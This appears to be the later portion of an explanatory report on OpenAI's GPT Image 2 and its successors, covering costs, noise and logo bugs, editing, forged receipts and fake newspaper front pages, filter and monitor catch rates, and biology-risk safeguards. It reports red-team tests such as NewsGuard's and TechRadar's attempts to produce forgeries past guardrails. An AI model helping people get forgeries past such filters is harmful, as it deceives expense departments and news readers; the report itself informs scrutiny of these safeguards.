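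| Low, 1,024 × 1,024 | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| Medium, 1,024 × 1,024 | $5.30 | $14 |
| High, 1,024 × 1,024 | $21 | $57 |
| High, 1,024 × 1,536 | $16.50 | $45 |
| High, 3,840 × 2,160 | about $40 | about $108 |

The last row is based on Willison's large raccoon picture, which took 13,342 tokens. The table leaves out input costs, which are higher for edits because GPT Image 2 always processes uploaded images at high fidelity.

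At two minutes each, 100 posters made one after another would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 270 attempts would take nine hours. Sending requests in parallel is much faster. OpenAI allows 20 images per minute on Build, the lowest usage tier that includes the model, and 250 on the highest. A Build customer could therefore submit all 270 requests in about 14 minutes. Very large images may take longer than OpenAI's two-minute figure. Luma, which sells access to the model, says a high-quality 4K image can take more than three minutes.

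Proofreading the posters will probably cost far more than generating them. If someone needs three minutes to compare a poster with its text, checking 270 attempts would take 13.5 hours, or less if the proofreader stops at the first mistake in each poster.

If the model drew the logo acceptably 98% of the time, independently on each poster, the chance that all 100 were right would be only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). Adding the logo in a design program avoids this problem, and a template there also puts the date in the same place on every poster.

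A designer who finds one wrong price on a poster can upload a mask, a second image that marks the area to change. But OpenAI says the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape, so the rest of the poster could also change. Pasting only the corrected area over the original in an image editor keeps the remaining text intact.

### Noise, logos and repeated edits

Some of the most detailed complaints about GPT Image 2 come from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*. The main one is visible noise, a fine pattern of spots or ripples across the picture. At first, the noise grew with each new picture in a session, ruining the images after three to five. The user who started the thread blamed this on ChatGPT reusing data from earlier pictures, and later marked the growth as fixed but said the noise remained.

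A related bug, also marked as fixed, made ChatGPT return the same picture whenever a user repeated a prompt in one session. The usual remedy for a misspelling is to run the prompt again, which would not have helped because the new picture would have had the same error.

The participants disagreed about the cause of the noise. One suggested an invisible watermark, another saw the pattern when ChatGPT had searched for reference pictures, and a third blamed the prompts. A user in the *Collection* thread quoted Boyuan Chen, a researcher from OpenAI's livestream, as saying a fix was in progress.

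According to the same discussion, the noise was worst in smoke, foliage, glitter and other fine textures, and least visible on flat, uniform surfaces. A menu on a plain background should therefore show less noise than a forest scene. The complaints are about texture, so they don't show how the noise affects letters, though small lettering is also fine detail.

Another participant in the *Collection* thread warned that asking the model to fix one thing can cause new problems elsewhere. That fits the *InfoEdit* results, where a card disappeared during an edit to the card next to it.

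These reports come from self-described hobbyists who joined a thread about bugs. They show that the faults occurred, but not how common they were among the billions of images people make each week.

Companies that sell design tools have more professional experience with the model, but also a reason to praise it. Kittl, one such company, scored it 4.61 out of 5 overall, on a scale where 4 means reliable with minor inconsistencies. It gave the model 4.8 for following prompts and reported that it could follow seven or eight requirements at once almost perfectly, including text, pose, lighting and composition. Kittl also found that the model sometimes took metaphors too literally and gave some objects too much texture. GPT Image 2 did far worse on *GenOlympiad*, which uses deliberately hard prompts, but Kittl's prompts describe more ordinary design work.

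Luma earns money when customers use the model, so the several weaknesses it lists are more persuasive than its praise. It calls brand logos "hit-or-miss" and says that quality declines over a series of edits. To address the decline, it recommends enlarging the picture with separate software between steps. The complaint about logos is the best-supported one here, because ZDNET had the same trouble before the release and OpenAI itself lists brand elements among the model's limits.

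### Forged receipts and front pages

People could once recognize many generated documents by their garbled lettering, but a model that writes legibly removes that clue. A forger also needs less accuracy than a designer, because a fake receipt only has to look plausible, whereas the festival's posters must match a given text. A wrong digit in the shop's telephone number may not matter. The forger can also discard failed attempts. At 99.9% accuracy per character, a 200-character receipt would be flawless 82% of the time, and at least one of two attempts would be flawless 97% of the time.

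In September 2026, a convenience store receipt generated with Images 2.5 drew attention on X because it was hard to tell from a real one, 梅林 (2026) reported in *本物そっくり“AI生成レシート“が経費精算の脅威に* for the Japanese site ITmedia NEWS. Money Forward, which sells expense-claim software, told the site that companies would struggle to detect such forgeries on their own. GPT Image 2 probably has much the same ability, since it scored 99 on *UltraText Bench*, which includes receipts among its scenes.

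Screenshots are even easier to fake. In WeLiveSecurity's *Beyond the screenshot*, the security company ESET warns that a convincing screenshot doesn't prove that a payment, booking or conversation is genuine. Faking one doesn't require an image model, because anyone can change the words on a web page in a browser and take a screenshot. Image models make faking faster and let people with no photo-editing skill produce a photograph of a crumpled paper document. In either case, it is safer to check outside the picture, for example by looking for the payment in a bank account.

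NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether OpenAI's image generators would make political forgeries. Its October report, *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), found that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. By early December, *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) had found that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. The dates suggest that the first test used Images 2.5 and the second Images 2.6, so neither is direct evidence about GPT Image 2. But Axios's mock front page from launch shows that GPT Image 2 could already attempt the format.

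OpenAI's own figures, in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, are very different. They come from prompts that the company wrote to provoke rule-breaking pictures. On the political prompts, 1.06% of attempts with Images 2.0 ended in a forbidden picture that the filters missed, compared with 0.35% for 2.5 Sunburst and 0.71% for 2.5 Flare. The most likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policies, while NewsGuard counted pictures that spread a false claim. A front page with an invented quotation could count as a failure for NewsGuard and still pass OpenAI's check, especially if the checking model couldn't identify the quotation as false.

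TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence* describes an afternoon of attempts in which ChatGPT's guardrails blocked some requests but not others. One afternoon can't establish how often the guardrails work.

For the original release, OpenAI described filters at two stages. Classifiers check the request before image generation starts, and a second model checks the uploaded images and the finished picture. Together, the two stages caught 96.1% of rule-breaking pictures in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced fewer such pictures, so the share of all generated pictures that broke the rules and got past both stages was nearly the same, at 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. The figure for Images 2.0 was higher in the September test, at 1.64%, but the test set and safeguards may have changed since April.

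OpenAI also marks its pictures with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and an invisible watermark. The watermark matters because taking a screenshot often removes the metadata. OpenAI described its tool for checking the origin of Images 2.0 pictures as internal, so an accounts department apparently couldn't run it on a suspicious receipt. Since Images 2.5, the company has used SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. A missing mark doesn't prove that a document is real, because a forger can use another company's model.

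### Infographics on dangerous biology

Before the launch, OpenAI also tested whether accurate infographics could cause harm. Its testers asked for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. In what OpenAI calls "limited cases", the expert judged the pictures accurate enough that they could help a novice with harmful tasks.

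OpenAI doesn't say how often these cases occur, so they show only that the model can sometimes get specialised content right, not how accurate it is overall. A teacher can't rely on diagrams from a model that is only sometimes correct, but that level of accuracy may be enough to raise a safety concern.

OpenAI responded by applying, as a precaution, the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. It didn't report that GPT Image 2 had crossed its formal threshold for that level. The company wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and a monitoring model now checks everything users upload and every image the model generates against that policy. If the monitor flags a picture, generation stops. OpenAI also uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and suspends some accounts.

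OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures in the risk category. It says the monitor's rates of missed cases and false alarms were comparable to those of its text systems, but it doesn't publish the numbers, so it's unclear how often the monitor blocks a harmless school poster about bacteria.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI replaced the expert review with a more systematic test. OpenAI gave the image models biology questions meant for language models and had them write their reasoning and answers inside a picture. Only the written answer counted towards the score. Both 2.5 models stayed below the threshold, but OpenAI kept the safeguards anyway. A model could fail a question by not knowing the answer or by writing it illegibly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the knowledge.

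### What Images 2.5 and 2.6 changed

OpenAI said that Images 2.5 more reliably changes only what the user asks for, keeps earlier corrections through several rounds of editing, handles more complex layouts, and includes more accurate content in pictures with real-world information. If the claims are true, these changes address some of GPT Image 2's main weaknesses and are relevant to posters and infographics. OpenAI supported the claims with demonstrations and customer quotations, which have the same selection problem as its demonstrations for GPT Image 2.

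For Images 2.6, OpenAI emphasised speed, more precise editing and animation. The table summarises the differences in the API, but its speed claims also cover ChatGPT.

| | GPT Image 2 | Images 2.5 | Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, according to OpenAI | – | Up to 50% less waiting than 2.0 | "50% faster than before" |
| Highest quality setting | High | Max | Max |
| Control over planning | No | No | Low, medium or high complexity |
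| Ways to mark an edit | Mask | Mask | Mask, or drawn circles and sketches |
| New output options | – | Transparent background | Editable SVG graphics, animated GIFs |

A picture that took 60 seconds with Images 2.0 could take 30 with Images 2.5. It would take 15 or 20 with Images 2.6, depending on whether "50% faster" means half the time or one and a half times the speed. The fast model, 2.6 Flare, can finish a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. Faster drawing makes repeated attempts less tedious, but the festival's proofreader would still need the same time to check each picture.

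OpenAI said in the launch announcement that 2.5 Flare delivers higher-quality images than GPT Image 2, but in the prompting guide it calls Flare's quality "comparable to GPT Image 2" and claims higher quality only for Sunburst. A developer who switches to 2.5 Flare for speed may therefore not get better lettering.

The new editing controls in 2.6 should help with small corrections. A user can circle one price on a separate transparent layer and describe the change. OpenAI says low complexity can suit a focused edit such as changing a sign, while high complexity can help with dense text and layouts but may add unwanted changes. The default is high, so lowering it may help when correcting a single digit.

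SVG output, which stores a picture as shapes that software can enlarge without blurring, partly addresses the complaint that GPT Image 2 returns only pixels. OpenAI recommends it for icons and illustrations and promises editable paths, shapes and colours, but doesn't mention editable text. The API first generates an ordinary picture, which a second model uses to write the SVG file. A misspelling in the picture could therefore carry over into the SVG.

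Animated GIFs leave less room for small print. An animation has nine frames by default, which share the request's pixel limit. If that limit is the same as for a still 4K picture, each frame can have at most 921,600 pixels (1,280 × 720). The lettering also has to stay correct in every frame.

Reviewers were divided about Images 2.5, the successor to GPT Image 2. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, written after 24 hours of use, found it faster and better at infographics, and called the improvements "welcome, if not groundbreaking". TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’*, published two days after the release and written by a different reviewer, investigated complaints on Reddit about noise. The reviewer ran separate tests and agreed with the users, describing a synthetic fuzz that obscured the sharpest images. Earlier complaints about GPT Image 2 were similar, so OpenAI may not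 have solved the problem before releasing Images 2.5. The two reviews don't contradict each other, since an infographic can have a better layout and more noise.

Willison tried one edit with 2.5 Sunburst, uploading a line chart and asking for a raccoon scientist studying it. The result had a readable title, axis labels and dates, with the raccoon in front. It also had three books titled "AI AGENTS", "SOFTWARE ENGINEERING" and "PRODUCTIVITY", which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Willison and WeGenBench had found that GPT Image 2 also added text, and 2.5 Sunburst seems to have done the same in at least this picture. Willison didn't report checking whether the plotted line kept its exact shape.

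The independent *GenOlympiad* results suggest that 2.5 Sunburst renders text more accurately than GPT Image 2, though the choice of prompts disadvantaged the older model.

### Whether GPT Image 2 is still available

Developers can still use GPT Image 2. OpenAI keeps a page for it with current usage limits and still calls it "our state-of-the-art image generation model" there. In its more up-to-date developer guide, OpenAI lists GPT Image 2 under earlier models and recommends 2.6 for new projects.

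ChatGPT users have less control over which version they use. OpenAI gave Images 2.5 to users on every plan in September, and its announcement mentions no way to keep using Images 2.0. A prompt that worked in ChatGPT in May might therefore give a different result now.

GPT Image 2 is now the oldest GPT Image model in the API. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, about 18 months after its release, and GPT Image 1.5 is no longer available either. Researchers therefore can't rerun GPT Image 1.5 to check how much GPT Image 2 improved on it, but for now they can still compare GPT Image 2 with its successors on the same prompts.
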